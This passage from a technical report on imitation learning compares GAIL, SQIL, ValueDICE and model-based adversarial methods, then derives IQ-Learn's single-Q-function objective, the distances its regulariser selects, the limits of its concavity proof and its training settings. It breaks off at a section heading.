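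Rescaling the observations to zero mean and unit variance is a detail that papers often leave out, but it often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. It could help or hurt depending on the environment. The form of the reward can also introduce a bias towards longer or shorter episodes, whatever the expert did.

Human demonstrations called for more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than demonstrations from trained agents, and it was better to give the discriminator only the states, without the expert's actions. GAIL's reward did better than the log-odds alternative on human data, but worse on demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because the log-odds reward corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite when the learner visits a state the expert never visits. In their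 human tasks the demonstrator could end an episode early and the learner could not, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrator exactly. They had human data for only two environments, so this explanation is tentative.

Orsini and colleagues scored every configuration by the environment's true reward, and their main measure corresponds roughly to the best of 13 random configurations. Someone who has only demonstrations needs another way to recognise the best configuration, such as watching the car drive. Training losses are a poor substitute, because when the discriminator can't distinguish expert from learner, the policy may be good or the discriminator may be weak. One set of defaults did perform very well on all ten tasks once Orsini and colleagues had adjusted the discriminator's learning rate and the observation scaling. Adversarial training can thus be made reliable,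 but finding the settings takes work. After automatically tuning a range of methods in a common set-up, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, recommended considering non-adversarial methods first.

### SQIL: a reward fixed in advance

*SQIL* (2019) removes the discriminator. It runs an ordinary soft Q-learning or off-policy actor-critic algorithm with a fixed reward of 1 for transitions from the demonstrations and 0 for the learner's own.

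These constant rewards still encourage the learner to return after a mistake. If we ignore entropy and set γ = 0.9, staying on the demonstrated path forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An action that brings the car back after two unrewarded steps is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while one that takes five steps is worth 5.9. The SQIL paper interprets the method as behavioural cloning with an added penalty that favours sparse rewards, and reports results competitive with GAIL on image-based and low-dimensional tasks.

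Each expert transition has a fixed reward of 1 and each learner transition a fixed reward of 0, but the average reward for a state-action pair still changes with the policy, although no second network has to learn it. If training draws equally on demonstrations and the learner's transitions, this average is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), exactly the output of the best discriminator. It changes as the learner improves because more of the learner's transitions, with their reward of 0, coincide with the expert's.

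Garg and colleagues object that a reward chosen in advance is too restrictive. It also leaves no reward to recover, since the labels only distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's. In their experiments, SQIL was not competitive offline, where the data contain no learner transitions to label 0, or on simulated walking tasks with one demonstration. It did match online IQ-Learn's perfect score in the Loop MDP, so the objection applies to harder tasks and the missing reward.

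### ValueDICE: a reward written through a value function

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced, removes the need for the learner's rollouts. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ρ to ρ_E, which can also take the form of a maximum over rewards:

max over r of { −log E_ρ_E[exp(−r)] − E_ρ[r] }

Only the second term needs data from the current policy. ValueDICE eliminates it by writing the reward as the difference between successive values of a function ν:

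r(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')], with a' drawn from π

Along any run of the policy, the discounted sum of these differences collapses. Each γν(s',a') cancels against the next step's ν, and only ν(s₀,a₀) remains. So E_ρ[r] equals (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)], which requires only starting states and the policy's own choice of action there. The complete problem is

min over π, max over ν of { −log E_ρ_E[exp(−(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s',a')]))] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] }

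The demonstrations supply everything in this formula except the policy's actions, so ValueDICE needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning step. Kostrikov and colleagues reported that its performance and sample efficiency were state of the art at the time.

The method still requires solving a min-max problem. Garg and colleagues object that the policy still trains adversarially, against ν instead of a discriminator, and that training may not converge.

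They also object that the gradient estimate is biased, because the formula takes the logarithm of an average. Suppose exp(−r) is 1 for one recorded pair and 9 for another. The true gradient gives the two pairs weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but an algorithm that processes one pair at a time gives them equal weight on average, however long it runs. Larger batches reduce the bias without removing it. Garg and colleagues list another form of the same divergence that replaces the logarithmic term with −E_ρ_E[exp(−(r + 1))], which a batch average estimates without this bias.

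Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, make the same point about bias and add two more. When demonstrations are few, ValueDICE mixes the learner's past transitions into the objective, which changes the problem it solves. The step that eliminates E_ρ[r] also relies on an assumption about the data distribution that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that ValueDICE was sensitive to which reinforcement learning algorithm had produced the demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, and could fail to learn the expert's policy. Sun and colleagues' own version, SoftDICE, also matches distributions, and they report that it recovered the expert's policy offline from one trajectory, so these faults do not rule out the general approach.

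### The case for adversarial methods

Research on adversarial methods has continued, for example in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), and two recent analyses prove that such methods can learn efficiently. One of these, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), studies MB-AIL, an algorithm that learns the dynamics as well as the reward. In each round, MB-AIL runs the current policy once and updates the reward using the results of all earlier rounds. It then keeps every model of the dynamics that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted return. This optimism leads it to explore where the models disagree.

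The guarantee assumes that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, and that the learner's classes of rewards, dynamics and policies contain the true reward, true dynamics and optimal policy. It also assumes the algorithm can solve its planning problem exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the horizon, apart from logarithmic factors. In the table below, ε is the acceptable loss of return, C_Π and C_R are the logarithms of the numbers of policies and rewards in their classes, and σ² is the variance of the return. The entries give the leading terms without constants.

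| Expert | Dynamics | Demonstrations for cloning | Demonstrations for MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Either | σ²C_Π/ε² | σ²C_R/ε² |
| Deterministic | Stochastic | C_Π/ε | σ²C_R/ε² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | C_Π/ε | C_R/ε |

MB-AIL has the advantage when there are far fewer plausible rewards than policies. If only one reward is plausible, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Behavioural cloning has the advantage when, for example, a consistent driver steers on a gusty road. Cloning only has to match the driver's actions, while an adversarial method has to estimate where the gusts take the car.

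For example, suppose the expert is deterministic, the dynamics are random, and there are a million policies and ten rewards, with σ² = 0.25. For a loss of 0.1, the table gives about 140 demonstrations for cloning and 60 for MB-AIL. For a loss of 0.01, cloning needs about 1,400 and MB-AIL about 5,800. The comparison depends heavily on the small reward class. GAIL and IQ-Learn place few limits on the reward, so C_R may be as large as C_Π, and MB-AIL's advantage then disappears.

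Li and colleagues also construct a family of hard problems in which every imitation method needs at least on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations. When demonstrations are few, the amount of practice MB-AIL needs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum for these problems.

They then tested a neural-network version with 64 demonstrations per task. On Humanoid it scored 5,816, against 5,885 for the expert, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for cloning. GAIL also beat cloning on Hopper and Walker2d, two simpler walkers. GAIL's score on Humanoid was far below the expert-level result that Ho and Ermon reported for the same task. The two studies differ in their data and training set-ups, so the cause is unclear, but it is hard to predict how well a particular implementation will do from knowing only that it uses GAIL.

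Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, ask whether the curvature from regularisation also reduces how much data is needed. Their algorithm penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus if the reference is uniform. It also penalises the squared reward, averaged over a mixture of expert and learner pairs. After K rounds of practice and with N demonstrations, the gap in the regularised objective is of order 1/K + 1/N, even if the expert is stochastic. For unregularised adversarial imitation with a stochastic expert, the worst-case rates are 1/√K and 1/√N.

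The improvement comes from the curvature of the objective near its solution. With N demonstrations, sampling noise of order 1/√N moves the estimated best reward by a similar amount. The curvature makes the resulting error proportional to the square of that movement, so it is of order 1/N. With 100 demonstrations, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1 at every step, that the reward class is convex and not too complex, and that the class of Q-functions can represent every update the algorithm might compute (Bellman completeness). It also requires the strengths of both penalties to stay fixed, which limits what the theorem shows about return. The penalties shift the solution away from exact imitation, and weakening them to reduce the shift makes the bound larger. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates do not carry over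 to the unregularised gap, so the earlier lower bounds still hold. The amount of practice required also contains a factor of the horizon to the fifth power, which is ten billion for a run of 100 steps.

Neither theorem shows that GAIL's alternating gradient steps converge. Both algorithms add deliberate exploration. They also return a random mixture of all the policies from training, which corresponds to averaging the points in the xy example, whereas engineers usually keep only the last policy.

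Zhou and colleagues' result is also relevant to IQ-Learn, which combines an entropy bonus with a squared reward penalty. But the penalty in Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn objective averages over the expert's pairs alone, and Zhou and colleagues' bound becomes infinite as the weight on the learner's pairs goes to zero, so the bound gives no guarantee for that objective.

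## Writing reward and policy as one Q-function

IQ-Learn starts from the same max-min problem as GAIL but solves only for a Q-function. Any Q-function implies a policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives the reward for which that policy is optimal. Garg and colleagues use these two relations to eliminate the reward and the policy from the problem, so training maximises a single objective over Q. Their derivation assumes finitely many states and actions, with a separate Q-value stored for each state-action pair.

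The objective, in the form that Ho and Ermon gave it, is

L(π,r) = E_ρ_E[r] − E_ρ[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

with a maximum over r and a minimum over π. The term E_ρ[r] is the one that requires new rollouts whenever the policy changes.

### From Q to a reward and back

The soft value also makes sense for a policy π that is not the best one for Q. It is then the policy's average Q plus its entropy:

V^π(s) = E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

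The inverse soft Bellman operator, T^π, takes a Q-function and returns a reward:

(T^πQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]

The soft Bellman equation adds the discounted next-state value to the reward to get Q, so subtracting that value from Q recovers the reward. In the example of the centred car, Q was 2 for holding the wheel, 0 for steering left and −1 for steering right, and V was 2.17. Suppose that γ = 0.9, that holding keeps the car centred, and that steering either way leads to a state where V is 1. The reward for holding is then 2 − 0.9 × 2.17, or about 0.05. The rewards for steering left and right are −0.9 and −1.9.

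For a fixed policy, this map is one-to-one: every Q gives one reward, and every reward comes from exactly one Q. To see why, let P^π be the matrix that averages a function over the next state and the policy's next action. The definition of the operator then becomes

r − log π = (I − γP^π)(Q − log π)

Because γ is less than 1, the matrix I − γP^π has an inverse, the convergent series I + γP^π + (γP^π)² and so on. Applying it to both sides gives

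Q − log π = Σₜ (γP^π)ᵗ (r − log π)

The right-hand side adds up discounted future rewards and values of −log π, whose average is the entropy.

That argument holds the policy fixed, but in IQ-Learn the policy changes with Q. The map is still one-to-one because the soft Bellman operator is a contraction, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves. The function log Σ exp Q never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so applying the operator to two different Q-tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 applications reduce the gap to less than 1% of its original size. For a given reward, every starting table converges to the same limit, so each reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function.

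The expert's behaviour still does not determine the reward. Adding a number c(s) to all the Q-values in state s leaves the action probabilities unchanged but changes the reward by c(s) − γE[c(s')]. If we add 10 to the three Q-values of the centred car, the reward for holding rises by 10 − 9 = 1 and the rewards for steering rise by 10, but the best policy stays the same. The terms E_ρ_E[r] and E_ρ[r] change by equal amounts, so only the regulariser ψ distinguishes between such rewards.

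### Removing the learner's expectation

Substituting T^πQ for r in L gives a function of the policy and Q:

J(π,Q) = L(π, T^πQ)

Since the map is one-to-one, maximising L over all rewards gives the same value as maximising J over all Q-functions, whatever the policy. So far this has changed only the notation. The gain comes from the two terms that depend on the learner's behaviour, −E_ρ[r] and −H(π). Together they equal minus

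E_ρ[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s') − log π(a|s)] = E_ρ[V^π(s) − γV^π(s')]

The equality holds because averaging Q − log π over the policy's actions gives V^π(s). Along a run, the discounted sum of these differences collapses to V^π(s₀), by the same cancellation that ValueDICE uses, which leaves

E_ρ[r] + H(π) = (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)]

Both sides measure the learner's reward and entropy per step. ValueDICE's value function leaves out entropy, but here the entropy term disappears along with the expected reward, and the objective becomes

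J(π,Q) = E_ρ_E[Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')]] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)] − ψ(T^πQ)

The formula needs only the expert's state-action pairs, the states that follow them, and the starting states, so it no longer requires rollouts. The policy affects the result only through V^π.

### The best policy for a given Q

Garg and colleagues then restrict the regulariser to the form

ψ(r) = E_ρ_E[r − φ(r)]

where φ is a concave function, meaning that its slope never increases. The penalty is an average over the expert's pairs, and its first term cancels the expert's expected reward:

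J(π,Q) = E_ρ_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')])] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)]

Suppose for now that φ never decreases. V^π has a minus sign in both terms of J, so the policy that minimises J is the one that maximises V^π. The policy derived earlier from the soft values, π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), does this in every state at once, so there is no trade-off between states.

Finding the best policy for a fixed reward normally takes a complete run of reinforcement learning. The inner problem is easy here because Q is fixed instead of the reward. Q already includes the later consequences of each action, so choosing well only requires comparing the numbers in one row of the table. If the policy changes while Q stays fixed, the reward T^πQ changes too.

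Inserting π_Q leaves the IQ-Learn objective, in which V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a):

J*(Q) = E_ρ_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

Training maximises this expression over Q. The first term rewards high reward on the expert's pairs, and the second penalises high values in the starting states. Raising every Q-value by c adds (1 − γ)c to each reward and subtracts the same amount through the second term, so a uniform increase leaves the expression unchanged unless φ weights high and low rewards differently.

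The xy example shows the effect of solving the inner problem. With the added curvature, the objective was xy + x²/2 − y²/2, minimised over x and maximised over y. The best x for a given y is −y, and substituting it leaves −y². Each gradient step of size 0.1 now multiplies y by 0.8, so y shrinks towards zero without circling. Without the curvature, and with x between −1 and 1, the same substitution would give −|y|, which has a sharp corner at its maximum. In IQ-Learn, the entropy bonus supplies the curvature on the policy's side. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) objects that the method relies heavily on regularisation because the underlying function can be highly nonsmooth.

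### Earlier versions of the idea

Learning a value function and calculating the reward from it is older than IQ-Learn. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, did so for a special class of problems. In these problems, the controller chooses the distribution of the next state directly. It pays a cost q(x) for being in state x, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution it chooses and p(x'|x), which describes how the system moves when left alone. If v(x) is the lowest expected cost from x onwards, the best controller moves to x' with probability proportional to p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')). The method fits v to recorded transitions by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem. For tasks that end on reaching a goal, it then computes the cost from

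q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

This is an inverse Bellman operator with costs in place of rewards. Searching over q directly would require solving the control problem again for every candidate. On a grid world with obstacles, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gave the same answer as Dvijotham and Todorov's method but took about 20 times as long. The grid world was an ordinary Markov decision process, which their framework only approximates. The resulting policy's expected cost was 6% above the optimum on a small grid and 0.3% above it on a larger one. Unlike IQ-Learn, their method requires knowing p.

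Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2016) also used an inverse Bellman operator in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Garg and colleagues credit both papers with using an operator similar to their own to note a formal equivalence between imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

Econometricians derived the same equations using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a random shock changes the value of each option, and a person chooses the option with the highest resulting value. The analyst sees the choice but not the shocks. Kang proves that, with shocks of a suitable distribution and scale, these models have the same Q-function and action probabilities as the entropy-regularised model. Data on behaviour therefore can't show whether a driver's choices vary because of unseen shocks or because the driver prefers some randomness.

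The closest predecessor is O-NAIL, which Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, derived from ValueDICE. Each round has two steps:

1. With the current policy fixed, estimate a Q-function by solving ValueDICE's inner maximisation.
2. Move the policy towards one proportional to the current policy times exp Q. The factor for the current policy penalises large departures from it.

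O-NAIL thus replaces ValueDICE's adversarial policy update with an ordinary soft update. Arenz and Neumann prove that, if the Q-function has no estimation error, updates of any size improve the policy and training converges to a stationary point. The proof covers only the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ValueDICE minimises.

Their experiments used simulated walkers and runners. On HalfCheetah, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy steps and 1,000 Q-function steps per round, compared with one policy step and five Q-function steps for ValueDICE. It appeared to clearly outperform ValueDICE, but Arenz and Neumann caution against reading this as a practical advantage, since they used no regularisation for either method. O-NAIL also needed to start from a cloned policy, and failed to learn when given a random one with the same settings.

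Garg and colleagues acknowledge that O-NAIL resembles IQ-Learn's algorithm for continuous actions. IQ-Learn adds a choice of distances, and it needs no separate policy for discrete actions because the softmax policy can be computed exactly at every step.

### How the regulariser selects a distance

If φ(r) = r and the reward is unconstrained, the penalty is zero and IQ-Learn reduces to behavioural cloning. The cancellation along a run holds for the expert's occupancy measure as well as the learner's, so (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] equals E_ρ_E[V(s) − γV(s')]. Substituting this into J* leaves E_ρ_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)], which is the expert's average log-likelihood under π_Q. Any difference between the two methods' ideal solutions therefore comes from the penalty or from a constraint on the reward.

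For a given policy, the best reward solves

max over r of { E_ρ_E[φ(r)] − E_ρ[r] }

and the value of this maximum is the distance between the two occupancy measures. With a table there is one reward per pair, so each pair is a separate problem: choose r to maximise ρ_E φ(r) − ρ r. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal-reward condition

φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E

Since φ is concave, its slope is small where r is large. Pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert have a ratio below 1 and get a higher reward, while pairs it visits too often get a lower one.

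For the squared penalty r²/(4α), φ(r) = r − r²/(4α) and its slope is 1 − r/(2α). The condition becomes

r = 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E)

A pair that the learner never visits gets the largest possible reward, 2α. If the learner's share equals the expert's, the reward is 0, and if it is twice the expert's, the reward is −2α. Substituting this reward into the objective gives α(ρ_E − ρ)²/ρ_E for each pair, and the sum over pairs is α times the χ²-divergence. The sum is infinite if the learner visits any pair that the expert never does.

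Garg and colleagues use α in two ways. Their summary of reward properties lists a penalty of αr², which corresponds to a distance of χ²/(4α), while their algorithm uses r²/(4α), which corresponds to αχ². A larger α strengthens the penalty in the first convention and weakens it in the second, so values can't be copied from one to the other without conversion. This report uses the algorithm's convention.

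Other choices of φ, or limits on the reward, give other distances:

| Limit or penalty on the reward | φ(r) | Distance | Best reward for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −R and R | r | 2R × total variation | R if the expert's share is larger, −R if the learner's is |
| Changes by at most K per unit of distance between pairs | r | K × Wasserstein-1 | No separate formula for each pair |
| Squared penalty | r − r²/(4α) | α × χ² | 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E) |
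| The penalty implied by φ | log(2 − exp(−r)) | 2 × Jensen–Shannon | log(½ + ½ρ_E/ρ) |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's shares of visits to each state-action pair. Its best reward depends on which of the two visits a pair more often, but not on how much more often. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one occupancy measure into the other. A learner that always drives ten centimetres to the left of the expert's line is therefore closer to the expert under this measure than one that drives a metre to the left. Total variation is the same for both learners if neither ever occupies exactly the same state as the expert.

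The Jensen–Shannon row connects IQ-Learn to GAIL. When the discriminator is optimal, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ). The reward in the table is lower by a constant, log 2, so it is 0 for a perfect match, whereas GAIL's is 0.69.

The condition also implies that IQ-Learn cannot normally match the expert exactly with a squared penalty. If ρ equalled ρ_E everywhere, every reward would be zero, and only a random expert would be optimal under that reward. For any other expert, the learner has to stay a little more random than the expert, because that mismatch keeps the reward from being zero.

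### One state and two actions

The smallest example has one state, two actions and γ = 0. The next state has no effect on the reward, so the reward is Q itself. The expert picks the first action 90% of the time, there are unlimited demonstrations, and α = 1. Writing Q₁ and Q₂ for the two Q-values, the objective is

J*(Q) = 0.9(Q₁ − Q₁²/4) + 0.1(Q₂ − Q₂²/4) − log(exp Q₁ + exp Q₂)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

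Q₁ = 2(1 − p/0.9) and Q₂ = 2(1 − (1 − p)/0.1)

where p is the probability that π_Q gives to the first action. That probability depends on the difference between the Q-values: p = 1/(1 + exp(Q₂ − Q₁)). Only one value of p satisfies all three equations, about 0.829. The Q-values are then about 0.158 and −1.42.

These are also the rewards, so the optimal-reward condition should reproduce them from the occupancy shares. It gives 2(1 − 0.829/0.9) = 0.158 for the first action and 2(1 − 0.171/0.1) = −1.42 for the second. The expert's average reward is 0.9 × 0.158 − 0.1 × 1.42, which is zero apart from rounding. The average of 2α(1 − ρ/ρ_E) over the expert's pairs is always zero if the learner visits only pairs that the expert also visits. The squared penalty therefore fixes the overall level of the reward, which cloning leaves arbitrary.

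Behavioural cloning would give exactly 90% here, while IQ-Learn gives 83%. The cloning loss is 0.325 for the cloned policy and 0.345 for IQ-Learn's. To represent the cloned policy, Q₁ and Q₂ would have to differ by log 9, or about 2.20, and the smallest possible penalty on such values is 0.109. IQ-Learn's solution has a penalty of 0.056, and this reduction of 0.053 outweighs the 0.020 increase in cloning loss.

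A weaker penalty brings the policy closer to the expert's:

| α | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 89.9% |

Reducing the weight on entropy has the same effect. Rescaling the rewards by τ shows that an entropy weight of τ gives the same policy as a weight of 1 with a penalty scale of α/τ. Garg and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.01 on their small control tasks and simulated walkers. With α = 1, that weight would raise the policy's figure in the example from 83% to 89.9%.

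A hard limit on the reward has a different effect. If Q₁ and Q₂ only have to lie between −R and R, they can represent the cloned policy when R is at least 1.10, and IQ-Learn then returns exactly 90%. With R = 0.5, the value in Garg and colleagues' notes on total variation, the Q-values can differ by at most 1, so the policy reaches only 73%.

More demonstrations would not remove the 7-point gap, because the example already assumes unlimited data. In their comparison of methods, Garg and colleagues say IQ-Learn is proven to converge to the correct policy given enough data. Here "correct" must mean the solution of the regularised problem, which their appendix says stays close to the expert policy but may not equal it. The example is unfavourable to IQ-Learn, since with γ = 0 there are no dynamics to exploit. It therefore shows only the error that the penalty introduces. In a longer task, the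 benefit of using the Bellman equation has to outweigh that error.

### What the concavity proof covers

Garg and colleagues state that J* is concave in Q, which would make any local maximum a global one. In their proof, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) is convex in Q, so the reward Q − γE[V(s')] and the term −(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] are both concave. Applying a concave, non-decreasing φ to the reward keeps it concave, so the sum of the two terms in J* is concave too.

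The squared penalty does not satisfy the condition on φ, because r − r²/(4α) rises until r = 2α and then falls. With α = 1, it peaks at r = 2, and a reward of 3 gives the same value as a reward of 1. A hard upper limit of R on the reward also fails the condition, because it is equivalent to setting φ to minus infinity above R. The proof therefore does not cover the χ² version, which Garg and colleagues used for all their main online experiments.

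J* is not always concave. Take one state with two actions that both lead back to it, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. The average of J* at the Q-values (61, 59) and (59, 61) is −7.59, however often the expert takes each action. Halfway between them, at (60, 60), J* is −7.92. A concave function is never lower at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends. The rewards at the midpoint are about 5.4, far above 2α = 2.

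The appendix to the IQ-Learn paper proves a weaker result for this case. The optimal-reward condition makes the slope φ'(r) at the best reward equal to ρ/ρ_E, which cannot be negative. So for any policy, the best Q gives rewards of at most 2α, the point where φ stops rising. Garg and colleagues show that J has exactly one saddle point in this region and none outside it. They acknowledge that J is less well behaved when rewards exceed 2α. For example, π_Q may no longer minimise J for the given Q, and a policy that followed the gradient of J could move away from π_Q. The soft actor-critic update moves the policy towards π_Q whatever the reward. They conclude from this that training with that update will converge given enough steps, but they do not formally prove this for the alternating updates.

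When Q is a table, any point where the gradient of J* is zero is a global maximum, even if J* is not concave. As a function of the reward, the objective is the minimum of L(π,r) over all policies. For each policy, L is concave in r whether or not φ decreases, so the minimum is concave too. J* is the same function after a change of variable from r to Q. That change is smooth and one-to-one, and its derivative, I − γP^π with π = π_Q, is invertible. The change can make J* non-concave, as in the looping example, but the gradient of J* is still zero only where the gradient with respect to r is zero, and concavity in r makes any such point a global maximum.

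Such a table may not exist if the demonstrations omit some state-action pairs. Suppose the one-state example had a third action, with Q-value Q₃, that the expert never takes. Q₃ would appear only in the term −log Σ exp Q, so lowering it would always increase J*, and no finite Q₃ would maximise J*. Uniqueness of the saddle point depends on a strongly convex regulariser, but a penalty averaged over the expert's pairs does not constrain the reward on any other pair. When the data set is small, it leaves out most pairs.

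The result also depends on the form of the penalty. *SPRINQL* (2024) presents a method for learning offline from demonstrations that include sub-optimal ones. It uses a different reward regulariser and shows that the resulting objective is still concave in Q but not convex in the policy. The problem may then have no unique saddle point, so the method optimises a more tractable lower bound. *SPRINQL* describes the IQ-Learn objective as convex in the policy, but Garg and colleagues prove only that each Q has a single best policy, which is a weaker property.

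With a neural network, the guarantee no longer applies even if φ is increasing. Training adjusts the network's weights, and an objective concave in Q need not be concave in the weights. For example, −(Q − 1)² has a single peak at Q = 1. But if Q = w₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, the gradient with respect to the weights is also zero when both are zero, where the function is −1 rather than its maximum of 0. The derivation also assumed that every entry of Q could change independently. A network shares its weights across states, so raising Q in one state can change it in another, and the network may be unable to represent the best Q.

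Continuous actions weaken the argument further, because a second network has to approximate π_Q. Unless the approximation is exact, V^π is too low. Where φ is increasing, this makes J(π,Q) exceed J*(Q) by an amount that depends on Q, so a gradient step can increase that gap instead of J*(Q).

Sampling introduces another discrepancy because J* averages over next states inside φ, but a recorded transition contains only one next state. Kang points out that a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of the soft Bellman target but a biased estimate of a squared error. Suppose a gust makes V(s') either 1 or 3 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, using single samples in the squared penalty adds 0.81/4, or about 0.20, to its expected value, however accurate Q is. Minimising the sampled penalty therefore favours Q-functions that vary less between the possible next states. This bias disappears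 if the dynamics are deterministic.

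## Training with access to the environment

Online IQ-Learn estimates its objective from the demonstrations, which never change, and a replay buffer of all the transitions the learner has collected so far. Garg and colleagues implemented it by changing about 15 lines in standard code for soft Q-learning, for discrete actions, or soft actor-critic (SAC), for continuous ones.

### One training step with discrete actions

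A single network takes the state and outputs one Q-value per action. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample an action from the softmax policy π_Q, carry it out, and store the transition (s, a, s') in the buffer, with a flag if the episode ended.
2. Draw a batch, half from the demonstrations and half from the buffer.
3. For every transition in the batch, compute V(s) and V(s') as log Σ exp Q, and the implied reward r = Q(s,a) − γV(s').
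4. Take a gradient step on the network's weights that reduces the loss

−E_expert[r] + E_batch[V(s) − γV(s')] + E_expert[r²]/(4α)

Here E_expert averages over the expert half and E_batch over both halves.

The term −E_expert[r] raises the Q-values of the expert's actions relative to the discounted value of the states they lead to. E_batch[V(s) − γV(s')] replaces (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], the value of the starting states. The two are equal for transitions from any policy, because the values of later states cancel along a run. Garg and colleagues found that using the starting states directly made the network overfit V(s₀), and that an even split between expert and learner transitions worked best.

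The equality assumes that later steps get less weight, but a replay buffer usually samples all steps equally often. In an episode of N steps with zero value after the end, the differences V(s) − γV(s′) add up to V(s₀) plus (1 − γ) times the sum of V over the other states visited. At γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the starting state has a weight of 1 and the others a combined weight of about 10, so in practice the loss lowers the value of every state the learner visits.

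On the expert half, γV(s') cancels between the reward and value terms and leaves V(s) − Q(s,a), the cloning loss. Without the penalty, the whole loss is therefore half the cloning loss plus half of

E_learner[V(s) − γV(s')] − E_expert[r]

This expression would also equal the cloning loss if the averages were exact, but with few demonstrations it differs because it includes states that the expert never visited.

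The learner's own action appears in this loss only through the next state. In the Loop MDP, a transition from s₂ back to s₁ lowers V(s₂) and raises V(s₁), but does not raise the Q-value of the action that led back to s₁. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues also penalise r² on the learner's half, which they found made the Q-values more stable. This penalty pulls r towards zero, and therefore Q(s,a) towards γV(s'), so an action that leads back to a high-value state gets a higher Q-value than one that stays in a low-value state.

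Garg and colleagues found that this wider penalty helped in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. The demonstrations began near the top centre of the screen, but the learner started near the top left. With ten demonstrations, it learned to fly to the centre and then land as the expert did, achieving an average return of 250.

### Adding an actor for continuous actions

For continuous actions, SAC adds a second network, the actor, which represents the policy π. The value estimate becomes Q(s,ã) − log π(ã|s), where ã is an action sampled from the actor. Each training step then makes two updates:

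- With the actor fixed, reduce the loss above with respect to Q, using the sampled values in place of V.
- With Q fixed, change the actor to increase the average of Q(s,ã) − log π(ã|s) over states from both the demonstrations and the buffer.

If the actor lags behind π_Q, the rewards are wrong. For the centred car, V is 2.17 under the best policy and 1.43 under random steering. At γ = 0.9, an actor that still steered at random would therefore make the reward for the previous action 0.67 too high.

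For continuous control, Garg and colleagues also use a target network, a slowly changing copy of the Q-network that supplies the value of the next state. After each step, its weights move 5% of the way towards the current ones, so they would cover half the distance to a fixed set of weights in about 14 steps. Without this delay, raising Q in one state immediately raises the targets for the states that lead to it, and errors can compound.

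The entropy coefficient, τ, multiplies log π throughout, so that V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The derivation set τ to 1, but *RIZE* (2025), a later method with adaptive regularisation, includes it explicitly in the inverse Bellman operator. To choose one of two actions 90% of the time, the policy needs a Q-value gap of τ log 9, which is 2.2 at τ = 1 but only 0.022 at τ = 0.01. With a low τ, small Q-values can represent a decisive expert, but small errors in Q can reverse the policy's choice.

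### The settings that Garg and colleagues used

The main online experiments used walkers and runners in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and Atari games played from screen images.

| Setting | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Q-network and actor, each with two hidden layers of 256 units | One convolutional Q-network |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 for Q; 0.0003 or 0.00003 for the actor | 0.0001 |
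| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0.0001; 0.001 also worked well |
| Target network | Yes | Little benefit, except in Space Invaders |
| Demonstrations | 1 or 10 | 20 |

The slower actor learning rate worked well and stayed stable on complex tasks, while the faster one could be better on simple tasks such as HalfCheetah. Apart from the entropy coefficient, the usual settings for the underlying algorithms generally worked. The MuJoCo experts were SAC agents, so the learner's actor could probably represent their policies, though this is less certain with human demonstrators.

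### Comparing statistical distances

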